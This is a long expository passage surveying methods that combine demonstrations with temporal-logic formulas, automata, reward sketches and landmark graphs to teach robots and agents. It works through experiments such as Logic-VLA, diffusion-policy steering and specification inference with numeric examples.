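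$$\frac{cm+n\bar y}{c+n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $\bar y$ is their average and $c$ is how many demonstrations the guess is as precise as. If the guess is 510 with $c=4$, and the two numbers shown are 548 and 431, the ideal prediction is (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5)/6, or about 503.

The table shows how many demonstrations a description with $c=36$ was worth to three of the models and to the ideal predictor. "With reasoning" means the model could work through intermediate steps before answering. In the last column, the description was wrong one time in ten, and the prompt included this fact.

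| | Reliable description | Wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 35 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 35 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning | 10 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | 28 | 3.2 |

The five models tested without reasoning each got less than a third of the value of the reliable description. With reasoning, four of the six models tested predicted almost as well as the ideal. Of the other two, Haiku 5.5 did badly when it had only one demonstration, and gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes.

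Performance also depended on the wording being precise. When the sentence gave the average as "about" some number, "give or take" another, Haiku 5.5 repeated the guess in 71% of the replies in which it had reasoned. That wording is vaguer about the probabilities but closer to how people talk.

A further test used a rule stated in words. The models sorted messages into two folders, A and B, according to six yes-or-no properties, such as whether the message requests a payment. A message went into A if it met two requirements, each about a different property, so there were 60 possible rules. A broad note named one of the two properties, which left 20 rules. A specific note named both properties and gave the requirement for one, which left two.

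A partial rule can gain value from examples, as the partial list of numbers did. Before an ideal predictor has seen any sorted messages, the broad note is worth nothing to it, because a quarter of the 20 remaining rules put any given message into A, the same share as among all 60. After four sorted messages, the note is worth 1.8. The specific note is worth 3.7 at the start and 11.4 after two messages. With reasoning, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol gained 9.9 and 9.5 from the specific note after two messages.

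### From chat messages to sketches and formulas

These studies tested ordinary language, codes that networks invented, and idealised descriptions. None involved writing a policy sketch or a temporal-logic formula, so any conclusion about either is an inference.

The experiments with hidden features probably carry over best. A chat teacher who can't see colours is much like someone writing a formula for a robot that has no detector for splintering wood. Both know which outcomes are bad but have no term for what makes them bad, though both could still demonstrate. Sketches are less like the chat experiments, because the learners already knew what "pink" meant before the game began, whereas "get wood" means nothing to an untrained agent.

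Chat teachers also didn't have to use any notation. If they had, the kinds of errors people make when writing formulas could have reduced or reversed their lead.

The rules in these games specified which objects, tiles or places were worth points. None required one thing to happen before another, or a condition to hold until some event. Chat teachers therefore had no occasion to misuse "until", and demonstrators couldn't benefit from recordings showing the order of events. The games also required little physical skill. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance, cooking and sport rely heavily on demonstration, even though these fields have large specialised vocabularies.

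The figure of 106 demonstrations does not necessarily mean that a description would replace 106 recordings of a robot, because each demonstration in that model is a single input and output, while one recording can contain hundreds of steps. The model also treats every description as being about either the right task or the wrong one. A formula that gets the wood and the workbench right but misstates the rule about water is only partly right, and Nguyen and colleagues leave descriptions like that to future work.

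## How can demonstrated behaviour be made to follow formal rules?

Demonstrations convey how to move, and a formula can state in one line a rule that recordings barely show. It makes sense to combine them by cloning the carpenter's movements and writing the rule about the water in temporal logic. But a cloned policy only predicts what the demonstrator would do next, so the designer has to decide where to apply the formula. The designer can use it to shape the policy during training, give it to the policy as an extra input, or use it to select and correct the policy's actions while the robot is working.

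A robot can complete a task and still break the rule attached to it, so researchers need to measure the two separately. For simulated manipulation tasks with added requirements, *STeP* (2026) reports how often the robot completed the task, how often it broke a requirement, and how often it completed the task without breaking any. Two systems without an explicit formula often broke the added requirements, so their rate of completing tasks without breaking any was much lower.

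### Adding the rule to the training loss

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, turned an LTL formula into a second loss and trained a robot to reduce both. Their network takes in the scene once and outputs a whole path for the robot's hand. The imitation loss $\mathcal L_d$ is the average squared distance between this path and the demonstrated one, compared step by step. The constraint loss $\mathcal L_c$ measures how far the path is from satisfying the formula:

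- "$a$ is at most $b$" has a loss of $a-b$ if $a$ is too large, and 0 otherwise.
- "And" takes the largest loss among its parts, and "always" takes the largest over time.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the smallest.

This is roughly STL robustness with the sign reversed, except that the loss stops at zero once the path satisfies the rule. The earlier robot had to come within 0.5 metres of a workbench and got no closer than 1.2 metres, so its "eventually" loss is 0.7. It also had to stay at least 1 metre from the water and never came closer than 1.1 metres, so its "always" loss is 0. The whole formula therefore has a loss of 0.7. Innes and Ramamoorthy use smooth approximations of "largest" and "smallest" so that gradient descent can reduce the loss.

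For $M$ demonstrations, the combined objective is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[\mathcal L_d(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\eta\,\mathcal L_c(\varphi,\theta,x_i)\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x_i$ for the scene at the start of demonstration $i$, $y_i$ for the demonstrated path and $\varphi$ for the formula.

The weight $\eta$ determines how much imitation the learner gives up to reduce a violation. Suppose the demonstrated path runs 0.2 metres from the water, the rule requires 0.5 metres, and the learner can shift the whole path sideways by $x$ metres. Up to a shift of 0.3, the objective is

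$$x^2+\eta(0.3-x)$$

which is lowest at $x=\eta/2$. With $\eta=0.2$, the path moves 0.1 metres and still breaks the rule. It moves the full 0.3 metres only if $\eta$ is at least 0.6. If just a tenth of the path has to move, 0.06 is enough. A weight that works for one demonstration may therefore be too small for another.

Innes and Ramamoorthy set $\eta$ to 1 and tested four rules on curves in a plane, adding each rule to a single demonstration that didn't follow it. The table gives both losses after training without the rule and with it.

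| Rule | Imitation loss, without → with | Constraint loss, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a point | 0.0046 → 0.0127 | 0.0695 → 0.0003 |
| Visit two points | 0.0035 → 0.0228 | 0.1257 → 0.0228 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0048 → 0.0079 | 0.0272 → 0.0002 |
| Keep below a speed limit | 0.0040 → 0.0045 | 0.0098 → 0.0090 |

The first three rules had a large effect, but the speed limit reduced the violation by only 8%. Each run has a fixed number of steps, so a slower path generally has to be a shorter one. The learner shortened its path by cutting a corner of the demonstrated curve, but it also had to stay close to the demonstration, which limited how much it could cut.

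A constraint loss of zero shows only that the path satisfies the formula in that scene. To prepare the network for new scenes, Innes and Ramamoorthy search around each training scene for a slight variation in which the path breaks the rule as badly as possible, and train on that variation. On 20 unseen scenes, this lowered the average constraint loss for the band from 0.0022 to 0.0002. For avoiding a point, the loss fell only from 0.0272 to 0.0192.

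The method was also tested on a real robot. A person operating it remotely had to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container, but often tipped the cup too early. The added rule required the cup to be upright whenever it was far from the container. With this rule, the robot delayed the full tilt, but it also brought the cup to the container sooner, because the rule no longer applies there. This was harmless with rubber ducks, but if the owner had been worried about a laptop next to the container, arriving early with a tilted cup could have made things worse.

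Translating a formula into a loss can introduce mistakes. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022) replicated some of the main results and noted that the original code had no loss for "until", the operator needed for "no workbench until wood". In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), Chevallier, Smola and colleagues added that the original definitions don't fully work for runs that end, and that the code differs from the published mathematics. They wrote a new loss for finite-trace logic and generated its code from definitions in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. They also proved in Isabelle that, as the smoothing is reduced, the loss tends to zero exactly when the run satisfies the formula.

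Even a correct loss is evaluated only at sampled points along a path. In one of their tests, a path of 50 points had to avoid a disc with a radius of 0.1. Without further constraints, the optimised path sped up and crossed the disc between two consecutive points. It satisfied the formula because none of its points lay inside the disc. With limits on speed and acceleration, the path took a wide arc around the disc. The speed limit allowed steps of up to 0.15, which were too short to cross the middle of a disc 0.2 wide but could still cut across its edge.

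### Labelling and grading the recordings

A formula can also be used to label the demonstrations before the learner uses them. *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2018) translates the formula into an automaton and runs it over each recording, labelling every step with an automaton state. As in the product construction, the policy receives this label as an input, so cloning can teach it to act differently on its two visits to (1,1). The detectors supply these labels, whereas TACO has to infer similar ones from a sketch.

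The agent starts with cloning, then practises by reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting closer to the next change of automaton state. In the experiment, a robot arm had to visit red, green and blue discs, either in that order or in any order. A policy sketch could express only the fixed-order task. The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, each lasting about 12 seconds.

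The trained policies needed about 36 steps for the ordered task, with or without demonstrations. Policies trained on a hand-designed reward used nearly all of the 100 steps allowed. The demonstrations mainly made learning faster and less erratic. This method's logic has no "always" operator, so it can require the agent to stay dry until the stick is finished, but not afterwards.

Some demonstrations may break the rules. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, use STL formulas to grade demonstrations and then build a reward function from the grades. Hard requirements, such as avoiding obstacles, take priority over soft ones, such as finishing quickly.

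Suppose the requirements for the stick are to stay dry, make the stick and be quick, each depending on the ones before it. Their method first gives these requirements the numbers 3, 2 and 1, then converts them into weights that add up to 1, here 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A recording's score is the weighted sum of its robustness values. If each value lies between −1 and 1, a perfect run scores 1. A quick run that makes the stick but goes through the water scores

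$$-0.67+0.24+0.09=-0.34$$

A good recording passes its score on to every state it visits, with more for later states. A bad recording passes its negative score only to the states where it broke a hard requirement. The wet run therefore lowers the reward at (2,2) but not at the workbench. The final reward function adds up the rewards from all the recordings, giving more weight to those with higher ranks. The agent learns from it using a modified form of Q-learning that ends a run as soon as it breaks a hard requirement.

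On a five-by-five grid, Puranic and colleagues used 3 demonstrations, one of them bad, while maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning used 70. On an eight-by-eight grid with holes, their method used 5 and inverse reinforcement learning used 800. The comparison gives their method an advantage, because its formulas already state where the goal is and what to avoid, while inverse reinforcement learning had to work both out from the demonstrations. Still, the results show how many fewer demonstrations a person can give if they write down what they already know.

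### Giving the policy the formula as an input

If a formula shapes the policy during training, the policy must be retrained when the formula changes. A policy that takes the formula as an input can receive a different one for each job. *LTLDiff* (2026) uses finite-trace formulas in this way for teams of robots. It also uses them to guide the generation of demonstrations, so the robots don't have to learn the rules by trial and error.

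*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, to fly a simulated drone through warehouses. An ordinary sentence gives the drone its task, and an STL formula adds requirements on the flight, such as a height limit. The system represents the formula as a graph of its operators and thresholds. A small network converts this graph into a form that the policy can process along with the camera images and the sentence.

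Nobody had to demonstrate the formulas one by one. Wang and colleagues began with 3,000 recorded flights, generated formulas by program, and checked which flights happened to satisfy which formulas. The final data covered 1,224 formulas. Training then had two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The policy learns to reproduce flights that satisfy a formula, with that formula as an input.
2. **Comparison.** The policy sees pairs of flights for the same task from similar starting points, where one satisfies the formula and the other breaks it. Training makes the policy favour the first over the second by a set margin, compared with the policy from stage one. A further penalty applies if the policy gets worse at reproducing the good flight, because it could otherwise reach the margin by getting worse at both.

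Each cell below gives the percentage of flights that satisfied the formula, followed by the percentage that completed the ordinary task.

| Policy | Formulas from training | New numbers in familiar formulas | New formula structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
| Stage one only | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
| Imitation plus a reward for robustness | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
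| Both stages | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

Compared with the policy that had no formula, the two stages raised satisfaction by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points and lowered task success by at most 1.8 points. Rewarding robustness directly was much more damaging. A flight that already satisfies the formula can still get more reward by satisfying it with a bigger margin, even if that takes it away from its target. Doubling the weight on robustness raised satisfaction on the training formulas to only 78.8% and cut task success to 45.0%. Innes and Ramamoorthy's loss, which stops at zero, might avoid some of this damage, but the comparison didn't include a loss like it.

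The structure of the formula also mattered. When Wang and colleagues added the formula to the instruction as text instead of a graph, satisfaction fell from 82.0% to 66.5% on formulas from training. With new numbers, it fell from 74.8% to 70.1%.

Between 18% and 25% of the flights still broke their formula. The separate percentages also don't show how many flights both satisfied the formula and completed the task. If 82% did the first and 89% did the second, the share that did both could be anywhere from 71% to 82%. The formulas were fairly simple in that they only compared the drone's coordinates with fixed numbers. A rule about keeping away from a moving forklift would be a harder test.

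### Scoring proposed movements at run time

A policy that learns from formulas needs examples of them, and the number of possible formulas grows quickly. With $M$ events that can occur in any order and repeat, there are $M^K$ sequences of length $K$. Four places to visit give $4^5$ = 1,024 sequences of five, and ten places give 100,000. It is impractical to demonstrate every sequence, but easy to show how to get to each of the ten places.

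Zoellner and colleagues therefore train without the formula. They train two networks on the same demonstrations. One is a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into a short sequence of actions, so different noise produces different proposals. The other is a predictor, which learns, for every short movement in the recordings, which propositions were true the next time any of them changed. That change may come long after the movement ends, so the predictor can learn that reaching towards a switch usually leads to the light coming on.

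The robot then repeats this cycle:

1. The policy proposes several movements, 32 in the navigation experiment.
2. For each one, the predictor estimates how likely each proposition is to be true at the next change.
3. The automaton determines which of its states each possible outcome would lead to.
4. Each automaton state has a value of $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of transitions still needed for success. A state from which success is impossible has a value of 0.
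5. The robot carries out the movement with the highest expected value, and the detectors update the automaton.

In the stick task with $\gamma=0.9$, *empty-handed* is worth 0.81, *carrying* 0.9, *done* 1 and *failed* 0. Suppose the agent is empty-handed and the policy proposes three movements:

| Proposed movement | Chance of wood | Chance of water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the wood by a dry route | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |
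| Towards the wood along the bank | 90% | 30% | 0.62 |
| Towards the workbench | 0% | 0% | 0.81 |

The method treats the propositions as independent, so the dry route leads to *carrying* with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and leaves the agent without the wood with probability 0.095. The route's score is 0.855 × 0.9 + 0.095 × 0.81, or about 0.85, and the agent sets off for the wood. Once it has the wood, the workbench scores higher by the same calculation. A longer sequence only means making this choice more times, so neither network has to predict further ahead.

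The choice of $\gamma$ affects how much risk the agent takes. If the dry route had a 10% chance of water instead of 5%, its score would be 0.80 and the agent would head for the workbench, which is useless without wood. With $\gamma=0.5$, even the route along the bank would score higher than the workbench (0.33 versus 0.25).

For the navigation experiment, the researchers recorded 10,000 scripted runs, each to only one of four coloured regions. The robot then completed sequences of one to five regions in every trial. The 94.3% average mentioned earlier for multi-step instructions came from a second policy, which they trained on six hours of people playing with CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button.

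Some rules, such as a new area to avoid, arrive only after the robot has started work. The predictor has no proposition for such an area, but the robot's distance from it gives a useful robustness value. Zoellner and colleagues therefore add an optional correction after the robot has chosen a movement. A third network predicts where the movement will take the robot, and the controller adjusts the actions to increase robustness. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot both completed the task and followed the rule.

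| Task and added rule | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the switch, avoiding a region | 42% | 98% |
| Move the door with the gripper at a set angle | 0% | 82% |
| Close the drawer with the gripper open | 0% | 98% |
| Average | 14% | 92.7% |

Robustness works well for these rules because it changes gradually as the arm moves. It was flat for goals such as "the light is on", so the predictor handles those.

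### Steering instead of choosing

Choosing among proposals fails if none of them is good. If 1% of a policy's proposals would follow a rule, about 72% of batches of 32 would contain none that follow it. The alternative is to influence the proposal while the policy is producing it. A diffusion policy removes noise from its actions step by step, and at each step the controller can push the actions towards higher robustness.

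Three of the same researchers had tested this a couple of months earlier in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026), using a robot arm that had learned from people to drop a can into a box. The new rule was to keep the can within 5 degrees of upright. A learned model of the world predicted what each sequence of actions would do to the can, so the controller could calculate which changes to the actions would reduce the tilt. The researchers ran each method 50 times.

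| Method | Completed the task | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 100% | 84% |
| Choosing among proposals | 98% | 82% |
| Steering | 100% | 4% |

Choosing barely helped, even though it used the same robustness score. This is strong evidence for steering, but only on one task with one simple rule, and the method doesn't yet handle formulas that cover long periods.

Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, tested how well steering can produce rarely demonstrated behaviour. Their method steers a diffusion policy in a similar way, but uses images of the desired outcome instead of a formula. They removed 99% of the examples of turning on a switch from the policy's training data. With steering, the robot still turned on the switch in 40% of trials. Steering also consistently did better than choosing among proposals when examples were scarce.

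Steering harder doesn't always help, because the policy learned to remove noise from actions like those in its training data, and a strong push can take the actions too far from that data for its corrections to be reliable. Du and Song note that this can make a movement jerky or incoherent. According to *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026), there is a trade-off between satisfying the constraint and completing the task, and this kind of steering generally has no explicit way to ensure that the robot satisfies the constraint. Setting the steering strength is much the same problem as setting the weight $\eta$ in Innes and Ramamoorthy's loss, except that the robot is already running.

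### Guarantees, detectors and missing movements

None of these success rates is a guarantee. A robot that fails 6% of the time would still succeed in 50 out of 50 trials about one time in twenty. Zoellner and colleagues report that a real robot pouring from a box of crackers succeeded in all five trials of a formula that requires pouring left and then right, forever. A robot that succeeds only 55% of the time would do as well about one time in twenty. The researchers also stopped each trial after three rounds, so the trials are little evidence that the robot could keep following the formula indefinitely.

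The August method also has more specific weaknesses, which its developers acknowledge. It looks only one event ahead and treats propositions as independent, which can produce wrong probabilities. If a robot is equally likely to pass a rock on the left or on the right, the method assigns a 25% chance to passing it on both sides and another 25% to neither.

Stronger assurances are possible for rules much narrower than an arbitrary temporal formula, such as avoiding collisions. *RAIL* (2024) adds a safety check to a policy learned from demonstrations. The check analyses where the robot's planned movement could take it. The obstacles may be new, but the robot must be able to observe them. The check also covers the time between steps, so a path can't pass the check by jumping over an obstacle, as the path around the disc did.

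Every method here that uses propositions also assumes that somebody has built detectors for them. In CALVIN, the predictor read object positions directly from the simulator. On the real robot, separate software tracked the box of crackers. The August method also needs these detectors during training, to label the recordings. If a careful demonstrator never enters the water that the formula prohibits, the predictor has no examples of a movement leading into water and will probably estimate that risk as close to zero everywhere. The separate correction for robustness can still help if the robot can measure its distance from the water.

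A formula also can't supply a skill that the demonstrations lack. If nobody showed the robot how to use the workbench, the controller can search the policy's proposals for one that satisfies ◇workbench, but none will. Steering can extend what the policy has learned. Du and Song took a policy trained only to arrange mugs and doubled how often it touched a computer mouse, although it still chose the mug more often. The model that predicted outcomes had been trained on data that included handling computer mice, and reaching for a mouse is similar to reaching for a mug. Innes and Ramamoorthy's loss can also bend a path through points that the demonstrator never visited. But a robot that has only poured from open cups would need practice or another demonstration to unscrew a jar, because that takes more than bending a path.

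## How can demonstrations fill in a partial specification or reveal a whole one?

So far, somebody has had to write the whole formula and build its detectors before combining it with demonstrations. Often a person knows only the outline, such as that the agent needs wood before it uses the workbench, but not how to define "holding the wood" in terms of camera pixels or how many points a piece of wood should be worth. Demonstrations can supply the missing parts. A learner can also try to work out the entire formula from demonstrations, so that nobody has to write any of it.

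### A map of subgoals, with examples instead of definitions

In *Illustrated Landmark Graphs for Long-Horizon Policy Learning*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2025) have the teacher draw the possible routes to a goal as a graph. Each node is a *landmark*, meaning a set of states such as "holding block A", and each arrow is the task of getting from one landmark to the next. For the stick, one route could go through a nearby pile of wood and another through a distant pile.

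The teacher doesn't define the landmarks. Instead, they put the robot in a few states that belong to each one and let its sensors record what they observe. Each example is a single moment, so it takes much less work than a full demonstration. The learner then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks an arrow and requests examples of the landmark at the end of it.
2. It practises reaching states that look like the examples. A network learns to predict how likely each action is to lead to such a state, and the policy favours actions with high predictions.
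3. It runs the new policy 30 times, and the teacher answers yes or no each time to whether the robot reached the landmark.
4. It uses these success rates to choose what to practise next, and eventually which route to take.

Like DIRL, this method plans by multiplying success rates along each route. DIRL needs a detector for every region, whereas this method uses the examples and the teacher's answers instead.

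Watson and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red block on a green one, and on mazes of increasing size. The learner got ten examples of each landmark. The table gives success rates averaged over five trials.

| Method | Supplied by the teacher | Stacking | Largest maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark graph | Graph, 10 examples per landmark, yes-or-no answers | 97.5% | 99.5% |
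| Same practice method, no intermediate landmarks | 1,000 examples of the finished task | 39.2% | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning with a diffusion policy | 1,000 full demonstrations | 28% | 68.9% |
| Reward machine | The same steps, with hand-written rewards for progress | about 1% | 0% |

The paper reports an overall gain of about 50%, but the gain varied a lot between tasks. The lead over the next-best method was 58 percentage points for stacking and 31 in the largest maze. Almost no improvement was possible in the two smaller mazes, because cloning from 100 demonstrations already succeeded about 99% of the time.

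The result also depends on how many landmarks the teacher draws. With too few in the largest maze, the learner never reached the goal. In another maze, the learner needed about seven times as much practice when the graph had more landmarks than necessary, but its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Watson and colleagues therefore advise teachers to draw too many rather than too few.

Alternative routes help when the teacher can't predict what the robot will find difficult. In one version of the stacking task, the red block hid the green one from the camera. When the graph allowed either block to go on top, the learner started with the visible block in all five trials and succeeded 95.2% of the time. When the graph required it to start with the hidden block, it succeeded 14.7% of the time.

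That flexibility required about 360 yes-or-no answers per trial. A program gave them all without error, so the experiments don't show how well a tired person would do. Watson and colleagues also tried training a classifier to give the answers, but even with hundreds of labelled successes, it often couldn't reliably tell success from failure.

Only the final landmark counts as success, and the others just guide practice. A landmark graph therefore can't require the agent to stay dry on the way. A run through the water also succeeds if the finished stick looks the same as it would after a dry run.

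### A reward program with blanks

A person may be able to list the events that matter without knowing what each is worth. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, let them write a reward function as a program and leave the numbers blank. Programmers call this a sketch too, but unlike the names in a policy sketch, its events already have detectors. If the agent could also put wood down, a program for the stick might be

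```
when the agent picks up wood:   reward ?1
when the agent puts wood down:  reward ?2
when the agent makes a stick:   reward ?3
```

Suppose someone fills in 1, −0.5 and 2. Picking up the wood and making the stick four steps later is worth $1+2\times0.9^4$, or about 2.3. Picking up the wood and putting it down again, over and over, is worth

$$\frac{1-0.5\times0.9}{1-0.9^2}\approx 2.9$$

so the agent never makes a stick. Zhou and Li describe the same loophole with a key that opens a door. The writer can close it by adding a constraint, here that ?1 and ?2 must not add up to more than 0. With −1 in the second blank, the endless juggling is worth only about 0.5.

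Many sets of numbers satisfy such constraints, and demonstrations narrow them down. The method keeps a probability distribution over the numbers that could fill the blanks and trains an agent on the most probable program. A separate network learns to distinguish the agent's runs from the expert's. The method then shifts the distribution towards numbers whose best runs are harder to distinguish from the expert's, and penalizes numbers that break a constraint.

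Zhou and Li tested this in three grid worlds where the agent sees only the squares in front of it and has to find keys, open doors and sometimes move obstacles. They started with ten demonstrations for each world. In the two easier worlds, a single demonstration worked about as well. In the hardest, six were enough, but performance fell sharply with fewer. Programs learned in small worlds also sped up training in larger ones, including a nine-room maze when the demonstrations came from a two-room maze.

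Two inverse reinforcement learning methods that had only the demonstrations failed in both of the easier worlds. Their failure is weak evidence about the demonstrations, because Zhou and Li's method also had a program that listed the important events. A better test fills the program's blanks with random numbers that satisfy the constraints. In a large version of the easiest world, random numbers worked better than the default reward, which is given only at the end, and the learned numbers worked better still. In the middle world, agents learned more slowly with random numbers than with the default reward. The program's structure was therefore enough to help on the easy task but not on the harder one, where the numbers also mattered.

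### Instructions for the structure, driving for the numbers

A person can also specify the structure of the policy itself. In *InterPReT*, the system from the driving experiment that Zhu and colleagues ran with lay people, a language model turns a person's instructions into a small program with named variables. Behaviour cloning then sets the numbers in it. "Keep a steady speed" might become

$$\text{gas}=k\times(\text{target speed}-\text{current speed})$$

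The sentence specifies that the gas pedal depends only on the gap between the car's speed and a target speed, and the recordings are used to find $k$ and the target speed. If $k$ is 0.01 and the target speed is 60, a car travelling at 40 presses the pedal 20% of the way down. An ordinary neural network would have to learn from the recordings alone that the other inputs don't matter.

The experiment had 34 participants, 29 of whom had little or no experience developing AI. Half gave instructions and demonstrations, and half gave only demonstrations to an ordinary network. They could watch the result and teach more until they were satisfied. On the training track, the two groups' cars were about equally fast, with average scores of 51.5 and 49.6, but the people who gave instructions used 44% less demonstration data.

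Their cars also coped better with changes, with average speeds 8.1 points higher on new tracks, 8.5 higher from awkward starting positions and 11.0 higher when random noise disturbed the controls. Both groups found their system equally easy to use. The instruction group took about 36 minutes and the other group 28, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Zhu and colleagues then reused the instruction group's data and found that the participants' sentences and the restricted form of the policy both contributed to the advantage. A program that the language model wrote without anyone's instructions did worse, and so did an ordinary network that received the features mentioned in the instructions but not the program's structure.

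The system also displays a summary of its strategy in English. One participant noticed that the summary used the word "border" for how sharp a corner was, and used that word in the next instruction. But reading the strategy didn't make people good at predicting its performance. Compared with the other group, they rated their car higher on the training track but not significantly higher on new tracks, where it was also better.

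The instructions can't take the car beyond what its teacher demonstrated. If someone drives slowly and writes "go fast", the program treats that slow speed as fast. The car also received its speed and the shape of the road as numbers, so a version for real roads would need software to extract these from camera images. *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026) describes an earlier version that relied on experts' knowledge of the task. The lay people in the InterPReT experiment wrote about 90% less text than that version needed.

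### Which rule would make these runs unsurprising?

When nobody has written any of the specification, the learner can look for a rule that explains the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that explains them, but that reward can stop working after a small change to the world. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent has to recharge without touching lava. The learned reward produced the right behaviour on the original map but led the agent into the lava once one recharging tile was removed. The rule "reach a recharging tile and never touch lava", by contrast, means the same thing on both maps.

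Their method compares the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. Let $p$ be the probability that the demonstrator satisfies a rule, and $q$ the probability that random actions would. If the demonstrator was following that rule, the probability of a run $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau\mid\text{rule})=P_{\text{random}}(\tau)\times\begin{cases}p/q & \text{if } \tau \text{ satisfies the rule}\\[2pt] (1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

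A run is therefore strong evidence for a rule that it satisfies but that random behaviour would rarely satisfy.

Suppose the stick task has two candidate rules, "make a stick" and "make a stick and stay dry". Random actions satisfy the first 2% of the time and the second 0.5% of the time, and the player succeeds at either task 90% of the time. A run that makes a stick and stays dry has a factor of 0.9/0.02 = 45 under the looser rule and 0.9/0.005 = 180 under the stricter one, so it favours the stricter rule by 4 to 1. A run that makes a stick but gets wet still has a factor of 45 under the looser rule, but only 0.1/0.995, or about 0.1, under the stricter one, so it favours the looser rule by about 450 to 1.

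The table gives the odds after six runs that all make a stick. The last column assumes the learner initially considers the shorter rule ten times as likely.

| Wet runs out of six | Odds from the runs alone | Odds with a preference for the shorter rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 to 1 for staying dry | 410 to 1 for staying dry |
| One | 2.3 to 1 for staying dry | 4.4 to 1 against |
| Two | 780 to 1 against | 7,800 to 1 against |

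One wet run doesn't rule out the stricter rule, because the player might have slipped. But it makes the result depend on how often we assume the player succeeds. If the player succeeds 99% of the time instead of 90%, a slip is less likely, and the runs alone favour the looser rule by almost 5 to 1.

Asking the player whether the wet run was acceptable would settle the matter. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) describes a method that uses demonstrations labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Its candidate formulas are built from three patterns: a condition that always holds, subtasks that the agent eventually completes, and an order among the subtasks. The stick formula fits these patterns. The method outputs a probability for each candidate formula, so its user can see when two rules are almost equally probable.

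Without a preference for short rules, the comparison with random actions scores "do exactly one of these six runs" far higher than either sensible rule, because random actions would almost never reproduce one of the six recorded runs. The 2017 method had no such preference. It treated all candidates as equally plausible beforehand, as long as the demonstrator satisfied them at least as often as random actions would, so the result depended on which candidates someone had chosen to list. Gold's theorem implies that good examples alone aren't enough to make this choice for every possible rule.

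### Searching without a list of candidates

In the 2017 method, every run that satisfies a rule has the same factor, however odd its route. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts a more detailed model of the demonstrator from inverse reinforcement learning, and also cuts the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a run.

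*Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, the method that inferred a drying rule from an agent's detour, uses that kind of model and also does away with the list. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give each automaton the score

$$\text{size}+\theta\times\text{surprise}$$

where size is the length of the automaton's description, surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded runs, and $\theta$ sets how much the surprise matters. The lowest score wins. This is the logarithmic version of multiplying a prior by a likelihood, and the size term keeps out long rules that merely list the recordings.

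There are infinitely many automata, so the method uses the surprise to guide its search. Suppose the current guess is "make a stick", and the player took a long dry route past a pond. Under that guess, the player's turn away from the pond is surprising. The method constructs a run that goes straight through the pond and labels it a failure. It then searches for small automata consistent with this label, picks one and repeats. Some of these labels will be wrong, so every few rounds it returns to one of the best guesses so far.

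In the recharging world, given one unfinished run and the rules about lava and the recharging tile, the method found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. Starting from two complete runs and no rules, it made a large improvement at round 15, when it found that touching lava means permanent failure. In both cases it learned the drying rule and found better automata than a search that tried them in order of size.

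The world had only 64 squares and a few coloured tiles, yet the experiment with two complete runs took about nine minutes. The method also needs detectors for the colours and a planner that can calculate how a demonstrator would behave under each rule. If the map contains no lava, the search cannot reveal that the agent must avoid it.

*L*LM* (2024) learns an automaton from demonstrations, labelled examples and a description of the task in ordinary language. The learner sends simple questions to a language model, which answers yes, no or unsure. The description made the automaton easier to learn, and so did letting the model answer "unsure" instead of guessing.

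### Learning the order of steps from a person's hands

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) makes inference fast enough for a real robot arm by assuming more about the task. A person arranged wooden blocks under a camera. The method finds positions where blocks often came to rest and treats each as a subgoal. Each automaton state is the set of subgoals completed so far, and each transition has a probability based on how often the person made it.

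In one task, the person demonstrated nine times how to build two stacks of two blocks. Four blocks can be placed in 24 orders, but in only six does each bottom block go down before the block on top of it. The learned automaton allowed six orders. When the robot couldn't find the yellow block it needed next, it used the automaton to make a new plan. An older method based on logical constraint solvers ran out of time on tasks with more than three subgoals.

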